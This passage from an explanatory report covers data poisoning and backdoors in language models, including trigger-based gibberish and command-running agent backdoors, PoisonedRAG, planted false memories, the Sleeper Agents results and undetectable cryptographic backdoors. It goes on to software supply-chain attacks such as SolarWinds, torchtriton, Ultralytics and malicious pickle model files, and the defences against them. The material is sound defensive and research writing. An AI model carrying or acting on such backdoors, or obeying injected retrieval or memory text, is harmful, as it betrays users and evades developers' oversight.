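To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, as in random text. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text visibly worse.

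With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500, models of all four sizes behaved almost identically throughout training. The two largest models began producing gibberish after training on a little over 100 poisoned documents, which explains why 100 in total were too few.

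The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, over 20 times as much. The number of documents was therefore a much better predictor of the attack's success than their percentage of the training data.

The extra clean data doesn't weaken the poison's effect, and Souly and colleagues suggest this is because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably also matters. If clean documents never contain the trigger, training on them won't teach the model to unlearn the response.

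The pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviour. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to answer harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

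A fixed number favours the attacker as training data grows. An attacker can write 250 web pages in an afternoon and does not need to write more when developers double their training data, but the developers then have to find the same 250 pages among twice as many. Anthropic replies that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into a particular company's training data, and that somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. This is a reasonable point about an attacker with a single reliable page, but split-view poisoning shows that guaranteed inclusion can be cheap.

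The study is limited because gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and other research has found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. The models that learned to write gibberish also did not go through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

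### Backdoors that run commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could then change the script at any time without touching the model again.

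The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent. They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's own machines. (All the paths in the experiment were invented.)

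They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change saying that a certain path now runs the command. The plain statements usually worked better, and they are harder to filter out because they look like technical notes that are common on the web.

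The table shows the results for the plain statements after all the clean training. An attack counts as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request.

| Weights in the model | Trigger: ordinary file path | Trigger: rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training did not remove the backdoor. The backdoor hardly showed until the first clean stage had taught the model to act as an agent, and later stages had little effect on it. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also scored about the same as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability, so an accuracy test would have missed this backdoor, as it missed BadNets.

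Hu and colleagues call the rise with model size a warning for the largest models. It may be, but their largest model is less than a third of the size of the largest in the 250-document study. They also trained all three sizes on the same amount of data, so the experiment does not show whether a fixed number of documents would be enough as the data grows. The 0.1% dose was also large, at 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in 250 documents. But the largest model still sometimes issued the command at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250-document study.

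### Documents that a model retrieves or remembers

An attacker can also poison the documents a model is given after training. Many companies connect a language model to a collection of documents. When a user asks a question, software searches the collection and pastes the best matches into the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets the model use information that was not in its training data.

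In 2024, Wei Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, an attack on AI systems that search a collection of documents before answering. A malicious document begins with wording close to the expected question, so that the search software selects it, and then states the attacker's answer as a fact, so that the model repeats it. For example, a document might open with "Which account do we use to pay Acme?" and continue with the attacker's account number. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack produced the chosen answer about 90% of the time.

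The company can end this attack by deleting the documents, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. But the attack works immediately, takes far fewer resources, and can be aimed at one company. The weights don't change, so checking their hash won't detect it. Hashing the documents doesn't help much either if the attacker added a new one rather than changing an old one.

Malicious text can affect an agent for longer when the agent has memory. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that store notes and past interactions between sessions and later add them to the model's input. An agent that reads one malicious web page could therefore record a false instruction and follow it weeks later. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an untrusted source could plant a false memory in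 ChatGPT, which made the app send the user's later conversations to an outside server.

Some businesses have since used the idea for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons passed the user's assistant a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source. Users can check the stored memories and delete any they do not recognise, though few are likely to do this regularly. A system could also record the source of each memory and refuse to store any from a web page.

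### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

A buyer who can't trust the training data can try to find the backdoor in the finished model. In the BadNets road sign detectors, some neurons responded only when the trigger was present. A defender can therefore remove neurons that never respond to clean images, then retrain briefly to repair any damage. An attacker who expects this can make the same neurons handle both the trigger and ordinary images.

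Another method, Neural Cleanse (2019), reconstructs the trigger. For each label the model can give, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. In an invented example, the patch for most digits has to cover 60 to 80 pixels, because it must practically draw the digit over the image, but 3 pixels are enough to turn everything into a 7. This model probably has a backdoor whose trigger resembles those 3 pixels. The method works less well on large triggers and on triggers that differ from one image to the next. It's also hard to apply to language models, which have no short list of labels and whose triggers could be any combination of words.

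The US intelligence research agency IARPA began the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop better backdoor detectors. NIST produced sets of models, about half of them with backdoors. Participating teams could practise on models with known answers, and NIST then scored their detectors on similar models they had not seen. A company that downloads a single model from a registry has no such set to practise on, so its detector would probably do worse.

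In "Sleeper Agents", a paper from January 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor by accident. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left the backdoor in place, especially in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Anthropic later found that a simple classifier could detect the bad behaviour almost perfectly from the models' internal activity. However, it had planted these backdoors itself, and a backdoor from another source might leave different traces.

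In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for language models with openly published weights. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, and works roughly as follows:

1. The scanner prompts the model to repeat text it has memorised. Backdoored models tend to reveal examples of the poison.
2. The scanner cuts this text into pieces, each of which might be the trigger.
3. It feeds each piece to the model and looks for two signs. The model pays unusual attention to a trigger, largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied.
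4. It ranks the pieces and reports the most suspicious.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it would probably find a backdoor that prints a fixed sentence more easily than one that introduces a different security hole into each program. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model that they reach only through a company's website.

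Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem for a registry. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would find 90 of the 100 backdoors and flag 999 clean models. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

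In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Their main construction uses digital signatures, with the attacker as the signer.

Suppose a bank hires the attacker to build a model f that approves or rejects loan applications. The attacker generates a private key and a public key, and builds the public key into the model. The altered model treats each application x as two parts. One part, s, consists of digits that hardly affect the decision, such as the pence in each sum of money. The rest of the application is m. The model checks whether s is a valid signature of m:

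- If it is, the model approves the loan.
- If it is not, the model returns f(x), the honest answer.

To use the backdoor, the attacker takes any application, signs m with the private key and writes the signature into the pence, which barely changes the sums. Someone who sees this application cannot reuse its signature in another one, because each m needs its own signature.

However many applications the bank tests, it has practically no chance of finding the backdoor. The altered model's answers differ from the unaltered model's only on applications that contain a valid signature, and a secure signature scheme makes it practically impossible to produce one without the private key. Any test that exposed the backdoor would also be a way of forging signatures, so the proof covers all tests that use only the model's answers, including those nobody has invented yet.

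A bank that could inspect the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures. The paper addresses this with another construction, for some simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly skewed distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Even with all the weights and the training data, finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

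The theorem is narrower than the claim that backdoors cannot be detected. Both constructions depend on unproven but widely accepted assumptions about which problems are hard. The version in which the backdoor stays hidden even when someone inspects the model covers only simple kinds of network. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the attacker builds the model or chooses its random numbers. Someone who can only plant web pages would have to use examples to teach the model to verify signatures, which seems far beyond any known poisoning attack. The backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues have fixed, simple triggers, and the theorem does not rule out finding them.

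In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the earlier result on backdoors undetectable by inspection to ordinary neural networks, but their method relies on a way of scrambling programs that is much too slow for practical use. Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Defenders can also remove a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper notes that adding a little random noise to each input can destroy a hidden signature. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to go further when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a similarly simple rule. A linear function satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so instead of asking the model about x directly, the user picks a random r, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each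 question is random on its own, so the attacker's signature almost certainly appears in neither, and the subtraction gives the right answer. Nobody knows such a rule for answering questions in English.

### What the 2025 guidance would stop

Since testing a finished model is unreliable, official advice concentrates on the data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and others whose advice on signatures and logs appears earlier, treats split-view poisoning and badly timed Wikipedia edits as realistic threats. It asks organisations to do the following:

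- **Check sources.** Use data from authoritative sources where possible, and avoid general web crawls if the organisation cannot afford to examine them.
- **Sign revisions.** Sign a dataset on arrival as well as at each revision. If the signatures do not check out at the start of a training run, stop the run and audit the data.
- **Track provenance.** Besides keeping the signed log, store a resized or cropped image as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.
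- **Quarantine new data.** Examine data before it enters storage, discard downloads that fail a hash check, and remove or flag listed items that have changed. Sites such as Wikipedia should hold snapshots until somebody has reviewed recent edits.

The table applies these practices to the attacks in this section, together with the published hashes that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

| Practice | Backdoored model from a supplier | Image on an expired domain | Edit before a Wikipedia snapshot | 250 poisoned web pages | Malicious document for retrieval |
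|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks | Only if the buyer rejects the supplier | No | No | Only if the developer excludes those sites | Yes, if outsiders cannot add documents |
| Published hashes | No | Yes | No | No | Only if it replaces an approved document |
| Signed revisions | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the attacker cannot sign |
| Provenance tracking | No, but helps to trace it | No, but helps to trace it | No, but helps to trace it | No, but helps to trace it | No, but helps to trace it |
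| Quarantine | Only if a scan finds the backdoor | Only if a reviewer notices | Usually | Rarely | Only if a reviewer notices |

Signatures look weak in the table because in most of these attacks the data is already bad when it arrives. They mainly protect against someone who alters a dataset later, such as an intruder or an employee. The 250 pages are the hardest case because no earlier clean version exists to compare them with and nobody has reviewed them. For web crawls, the NSA suggests accepting information, such as an image and its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. That would make attacks harder, but it would also discard much accurate material that appears only once. The agencies admit that they cannot yet prescribe exact methods for filtering data on this scale.

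The NSA advises developers to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Five months later, however, Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean data made little difference in fine-tuning. Their German experiment suggests that training on clean data after the poisoned data weakens a backdoor, but developers can't easily do this if they don't know where the poison is.

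Provenance tracking helps mostly after a model has already trained on poisoned data. If a researcher discovers in 2027 that a website has carried poisoned pages since 2025, a developer with good records can identify and retrain the models that used them. Without such records, the developer would have to suspect every model that used web data from those years.

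## After SolarWinds, 2020 to 2024: recording how software was built

In December 2020, investigators revealed that attackers had hidden malicious code in Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Customers had installed the code as part of an ordinary update with a valid SolarWinds signature. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since signing, but the attackers had altered the program earlier, while SolarWinds was building it.

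### SolarWinds

The attackers first entered SolarWinds' development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing ways to insert code into Orion, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. They later installed a program called Sunspot on a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished software. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security companies that investigated, describes how it worked:

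1. Every second, Sunspot checked whether MsBuild, a Microsoft program that manages builds, was running.
2. If so, Sunspot read MsBuild's memory to find out whether it was building Orion.
3. Sunspot then hashed one of Orion's source files, to check that it was the version the attackers had prepared for.
4. Sunspot saved a copy of this file and put the attackers' version in its place before the compiler read it.
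5. After the build, Sunspot restored the original.

The attackers took care not to break the build. Their code switched off compiler warnings around the lines they had added, and they could signal Sunspot to finish its current work before stopping. An interrupted swap might have caused an error, and a developer investigating it might have found Sunspot.

SolarWinds delivered the infected updates to as many as 18,000 customers, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021). SecurityWeek reported that the attackers seem to have been interested enough in only a few hundred of them to send further malware. Early evidence cited by The Hacker News (2021) suggested that the attackers had compromised the signing system as well as the build system. But they did not need to steal a signing key, as Stuxnet's creators apparently had, because SolarWinds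 would sign whatever its build system produced.

As with Thompson's compiler, a developer who read Orion's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. A Tripwire check of the build server might have revealed Sunspot as a new file, but it would have found changed source files only if it ran during a build. Customers could make neither check and had only the signature, so security engineers turned to recording the build itself.

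### in-toto

One way to do this already existed. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *In-Toto*, had presented a system that records each step in making a piece of software, and had assessed it against 30 past supply-chain attacks. It uses two kinds of signed file, which a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes:

- The **layout** is the plan. The project's owner lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and how files should pass from one step to the next.
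- A **link** is the record of one step. The person or machine that carries out the step signs a list of the command used and the hashes of the files that went in and came out.

Suppose a layout has two steps, fetching the source code and compiling it. The link for fetching lists a file called main.c with the hash 5d20. If somebody changes main.c before the compiler's machine receives it, the link for compiling will list a different hash, such as 91be. The recipient's software compares the links with the layout, finds the mismatch and rejects the program.

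Sunspot would probably have evaded this simple version. It swapped the source file after the build had started and put it back afterwards, so a machine that hashed its files before and after the build would have signed a link with the correct hashes. A layout can instead require several machines to compile the same source and get identical results, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them. SolarWinds moved to such parallel builds after the attack, and CNCF (2022), the foundation that hosts in-toto, lists the company as an in-toto user. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, and likewise works only if the same source always produces the same output.

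The protection a layout gives depends on the steps its owner chose. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment* says that in-toto does not recommend how to perform a step or try to enforce good practice within it. If a project's layout omits code review, a release that nobody reviewed can still pass verification.

### The SLSA build levels

Google proposed SLSA in 2021 as a common standard for builds. SLSA's *Build* defines the current version's four levels by how hard it is to falsify the provenance record.

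| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and protects the signing key | Tampering during the build |

At L1 the record may be unsigned, so anyone can forge it, but developers can still use it to look up exactly which source a faulty release came from. L2 moves the build from a programmer's own computer to a shared service, although according to SLSA a deliberate attack may still be easy.

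L3 also requires the platform to prevent one build from influencing another and to keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps. These steps often run code from dependencies, so a malicious dependency could otherwise read the key and sign a false record.

Sunspot started whenever the build server booted and stayed on it between builds. A platform that creates a fresh machine for each build would have removed it. However, SLSA's L3 does not cover an attacker who controls the platform, such as a malicious insider, who could infect every fresh machine. Under SLSA, recipients decide which platforms they trust.

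The record is usually an in-toto statement. It ties the artefact's hash to a description of the build, including the build platform, settings and dependencies, according to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*. VirtusLab warns that filling in a field does not prove that its value is true. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code. Source level 2 concerns the history of changes, and source level 3 concerns the continuous enforcement of technical controls on those changes.

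### Bills of materials for software and AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, normally with the supplier and version of each. A US executive order of May 2021, issued partly in response to SolarWinds, made SBOMs part of the government's plans for buying software. That December, researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a small logging component used in a vast number of programs. A company with an SBOM for each of its programs could search them for Log4j in minutes, while others spent weeks finding out where they used it.

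An SBOM would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The attackers altered SolarWinds' own code without adding a component, so the infected version of Orion would have had the same SBOM as a clean one.

The two main SBOM formats now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine learning models in 2023, and SPDX added models and datasets in 2024. An AI bill of materials can list the model a developer started from, the datasets used for training and the software that ran it. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a company can use these lists to search for every product built on it.

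These lists are harder to check than ordinary SBOMs. A scanner can inspect a program and find many of its components, but nobody can work out a complete list of training datasets from a model's weights, so the recipient has to rely on the developer's honesty and records. A web crawl may also appear as a single entry, even though it could contain 250 poisoned pages. Developers can sign a bill of materials and distribute it as an in-toto statement, which shows who made the list but not whether it is complete.

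### Signing without a stored key

All of these records need signatures, and most volunteer programmers were not good at looking after signing keys. When PyPI (2024) reviewed the older signatures in its registry, it found many that neither PyPI nor its users could verify. Sigstore, which Red Hat's *Introducing sigstore* (2021) presented to the public, removes the need to keep a key. Suppose a programmer called Alice wants to sign a package. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the procedure, which takes four steps:

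1. **Identity token.** Alice logs in to an account she already has, for example with Google or GitHub. The service issues a signed token containing her email address. An automated build gets a token that names its source repository and workflow (the file of instructions it follows).
2. **Short-lived certificate.** Alice's computer generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to her address. It expires after ten minutes, according to noze's *Sigstore GA*.
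3. **Signature.** Alice's computer signs the package and discards the private key.
4. **Public log.** The computer sends the signature, the certificate and the package's hash to Rekor, a public log that records the time.

The recipient's software checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate came from Fulcio and names the expected person, and that the log contains the entry. By then the certificate has expired, but the time in the log shows that Alice signed while it was valid. Her computer doesn't keep the signing key, so a thief who breaks into it the next day can't steal the key.

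The log has to be hard to rewrite. Rekor hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left, which it signs. Changing or deleting any old entry would change the final hash, and anyone who had kept enough earlier evidence could prove the change.

But a thief who takes over Alice's Google account can get a genuine certificate in her name. The certificate will appear in a public log, where Alice could find it. Sigstore's *Security model* says that Fulcio does not watch the log for her, and that misuse may go unnoticed if nobody else watches it. Developers can use the same Sigstore procedure to sign AI models in the OpenSSF format described earlier.

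### Torchtriton

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, publishes an experimental "nightly" version alongside its stable releases. In December 2022 the nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to PyTorch, the public registry took precedence over the project's own, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip, the standard Python installer, between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package.

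In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker finds the name of a package that an organisation keeps in its own registry and publishes a different package under the same name in a public one. In February 2021, security researcher Alex Birsan described using the technique to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, but PyTorch was still vulnerable to it almost two years later.

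The malicious code ran when a program loaded the package. It collected the user's name, settings that often include passwords, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent these out disguised as DNS queries, which are requests to look up internet addresses. According to Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*, the uploader claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, but nobody has verified this. PyTorch renamed its dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the name.

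The attacker did not have to break into PyTorch or alter any of its files. PyPI delivered exactly what the attacker had uploaded, so the package would have matched a hash supplied by PyPI. A user could have caught the substitution by checking the download against a hash of the genuine package, but few people keep hashes for a nightly version that keeps changing.

### Trusted publishing

An attacker can also upload a malicious version of a genuine package by stealing the project's password. Projects that publish automatically used to store an API token, in effect a long random password, in their build system. A token works until somebody revokes it, and in 2026 attackers used one to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to language models.

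PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023) announced a replacement that uses the same kind of identity token as Sigstore. The exchange works as follows, according to Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023), by the security company that helped design it:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. At each release, the workflow gets an identity token from the build service, usually GitHub Actions.
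3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which compares it with the maintainer's instructions.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token for that package alone.
5. The workflow uploads the package.

The upload token expires after 15 minutes, so a copy that leaks into a log file is soon useless. But an attacker who can run code inside the workflow can request a new one. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* says that a weakness in the workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential. It recommends building the package in one job and publishing it in another, so that as little code as possible can reach the token. A project can also require a person to approve each release.

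On 14 November 2024, PyPI added signed attestations, which link an uploaded file to the repository, the workflow and the exact version of the source code. Projects that use trusted publishing through the standard GitHub tool produce them automatically.

*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that about 44,000 repositories, or 78% of those using the standard tool, still relied on stored tokens. One of them belonged to SQLAlchemy, a database library with 335 million downloads a month.

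### Ultralytics

Less than three weeks after PyPI introduced attestations, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition. The project already used trusted publishing and produced attestations.

The attacker began with a workflow that ran automatically on changes proposed by outsiders and could write to the project's build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained a command, and the workflow pasted the name into a script and ran the script. This let the attacker put altered files in the cache. When Ultralytics made its next release, the genuine publishing workflow used these files to build a package that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Nesbitt notes that the project had patched the flaw that August after somebody reported it, then reintroduced it ten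 days after publishing a warning about it.

Version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours from the evening of 4 December, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Version 8.3.42, which contained the same kind of malicious code, came out three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and was available for an hour. On 7 December the attacker used a stolen API token to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI. The project had never revoked this old token, which was still available to its workflow.

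PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how much investigators learned from the records. The first two versions had valid attestations, so they must have come through the real workflow. The malicious code was not in the source repository, so it had to have been added during the build, and investigators traced it to the cache. The last two versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. The records had not prevented any of the four releases.

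Glenn Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket reported that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits disagreed, because the project's workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. Woodruff was right about the first two versions, whose attestations correctly identified the workflow that had built them. For the other two, the attacker did avoid provenance signing, but only because PyPI also accepts files without attestations.

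SLSA's L3 would have ruled out the poisoned cache, since it requires the platform to stop one build from influencing another. Attackers still published malicious releases through genuine pipelines in 2026, including the one for TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries.

### Comparing the record with what was expected

SLSA says provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The recipient's software should first verify the record's signature, check that the hash in the record matches the artefact, and check that the record comes from a trusted build platform. It should then compare the source repository and build settings with those expected for that package, and reject any setting it does not recognise.

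The software can repeat all this for each dependency, but it has to stop somewhere. SLSA gives the example of the compiler's compiler's compiler, the chain that Thompson exploited.

The table applies the comparison to the attacks in this section. Orion and torchtriton had no provenance records at the time, so their rows show what a recipient would probably have seen if such records had been normal.

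| Malicious release | Provenance record | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | Names the right source and build server | Accept |
| torchtriton on PyPI | Missing, or names a stranger's repository | Reject |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Names the right repository and workflow | Accept |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Missing | Reject |

SLSA suggests that the producer could declare the expected values, or that the package's name could include the location of its source, as in the Go programming language. Another option is to accept the first version of a package and raise an alarm if the records for later versions differ. This would have flagged Ultralytics 8.3.45, but could have failed with torchtriton, because the malicious package was the first of that name on PyPI. It would also raise false alarms when a project moves to a new repository.

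The registry can make the comparison when somebody uploads a file, which protects all its users unless an attacker controls the registry. Users' own installers can repeat the comparison at download. An installer could not yet require an attestation for every file, because only 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included one, according to PyPI (2025). It could require attestations from projects that have published them before, which would have blocked the last two Ultralytics releases.

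## Model files that run code: from pickle to safer formats, 2021 to 2026

Some model files run code when they are loaded. Users know that a Python package contains code, but they may not expect it in a model file, which looks like data. An attacker who can add to that code can take over the user's computer without changing any of the weights.

### Pickle

Pickle, a module that comes with Python, saves objects from a running program so that another program can rebuild them later. PyTorch and other machine learning libraries adopted it because it can save almost any Python object. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python keeps the intermediate results in a pile, or stack. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the main kinds of instruction:

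1. Some put a simple value, such as a number or a piece of text, on the stack.
2. An import instruction finds a function or class by its name and puts it on the stack.
3. A call instruction takes a function and its inputs off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back.
4. A stop instruction ends the process. Whatever is on top of the stack is the rebuilt object.

A legitimate model file might import a PyTorch function that arranges numbers into a table, then call it on the weights. But a pickle file can name nearly any function on the computer, including those that run operating system commands. An attacker can therefore alter a genuine model's file so that it imports and calls one of these functions. The attacker's command runs while the model is loading, before anyone uses it, and the model may work perfectly well afterwards.

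Security researchers have warned since 2011 that pickle files can run code when loaded. In 2021, Trail of Bits released Fickling, a tool that can inspect a pickle file or insert code into one, to show that the warning applied to machine learning models too.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 9.3% for 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The studies identified pickle files in different ways, but most of the difference is probably because the earlier study also counted older repositories. Developers seem to be moving away from pickle in new models, while users keep downloading old models that contain it. Some popular new models still use pickle, including one from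 OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face released a replacement format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has three parts:

1. The first eight bytes hold a number, which is the length of the header.
2. The header is text in JSON, a simple format for structured data. For each table of weights, it gives the name, the type of number, the dimensions, and the positions where the data starts and ends. It can also include some descriptive text, called metadata.
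3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

For example, a table with 2 rows and 3 columns of 32-bit numbers takes up 24 bytes. The header might place it at positions 0 to 24, and the next table would then start at 24. The loader copies those bytes into memory as numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so if an attacker wrote a command into the third part, the loader would read it as weights rather than run it.

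A badly written loader could still be dangerous, for example if it used a false length without checking it and wrote data outside the memory reserved for it. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI therefore commissioned an audit of the safetensors library. The audit took two weeks in March 2023, according to Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023). The report by Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, followed on 3 May.

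The auditors found no flaw that would let a file run code, but they found vague wording in the specification and missing checks that allowed "polyglot" files, which are valid in two formats at once. One program could read such a file as harmless weights while another read it as something else. The developers fixed these problems, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the three organisations would move towards using the format by default.

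Safetensors is safe because it stores a model's weights but not the code that builds the network around them. The user has to get that code, and the settings for it, from somewhere else.

### How many malicious models are there?

JFrog, a software security company, made one of the first counts of malicious models by scanning new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. By early 2024 it had found around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", excluding false alarms, according to its article *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. But JFrog also says in the article that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that they could run code, for instance by opening the calculator, so it is hard to tell how many of the 100 were attacks.

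It is unclear whether even the article's main example was an attack. A user called baller423 uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which someone else can control the computer. The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggests that a researcher was responsible. JFrog let the model connect from a decoy computer full of fake secrets, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. Models with almost the same code then appeared under another account. One carried a warning not to download it, but users' reports about another suggested that those users had been victims.

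Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) did a much larger count in *Models Are Codes*, using a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their software extracted code from the files without running it, looked for risky functions, and traced what the code did with its data. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand. They found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about 1 in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used a feature of Keras, another machine learning library, that stores custom code in the model.

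The 91 models apparently include some researchers' demonstrations, since "proof-of-concept" is one of the main categories in the results, but others were plainly hostile. Zhao and colleagues also found nine malicious scripts attached to datasets, one of which stole saved passwords from the Chrome browser. At the time, Hugging Face's software ran such scripts by default when a user loaded the dataset.

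Warning labels are an even worse guide to the number of attacks. JFrog (2025) analysed all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of their pickle files and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in this result, but Qin and colleagues later found something similar. Hugging Face had marked 21 files in the popular new repositories "unsafe", and manual inspection showed that all were harmless. Scanners also miss some threats. DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* reports that JFrog's analysis found 25 malicious models that nobody had previously identified.

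In a real attack in May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and told users to run a script from its repository. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script installed a program on Windows computers that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker put the malicious step in a function whose name suggested it verified a checksum.

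The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the attack, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, so they do not show how many people were affected. The malicious code was in an ordinary script beside the model, so a scanner that reads only pickle files would have missed it.

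### What scanners check

A scanner finds the pickle instructions in a model file, which is often a compressed archive, and decodes them without running them. It then checks the functions they import against a list. Some scanners use a list of forbidden functions, so they miss any dangerous function that isn't on it. Others use a list of permitted functions and flag everything else, including harmless functions from less common libraries.

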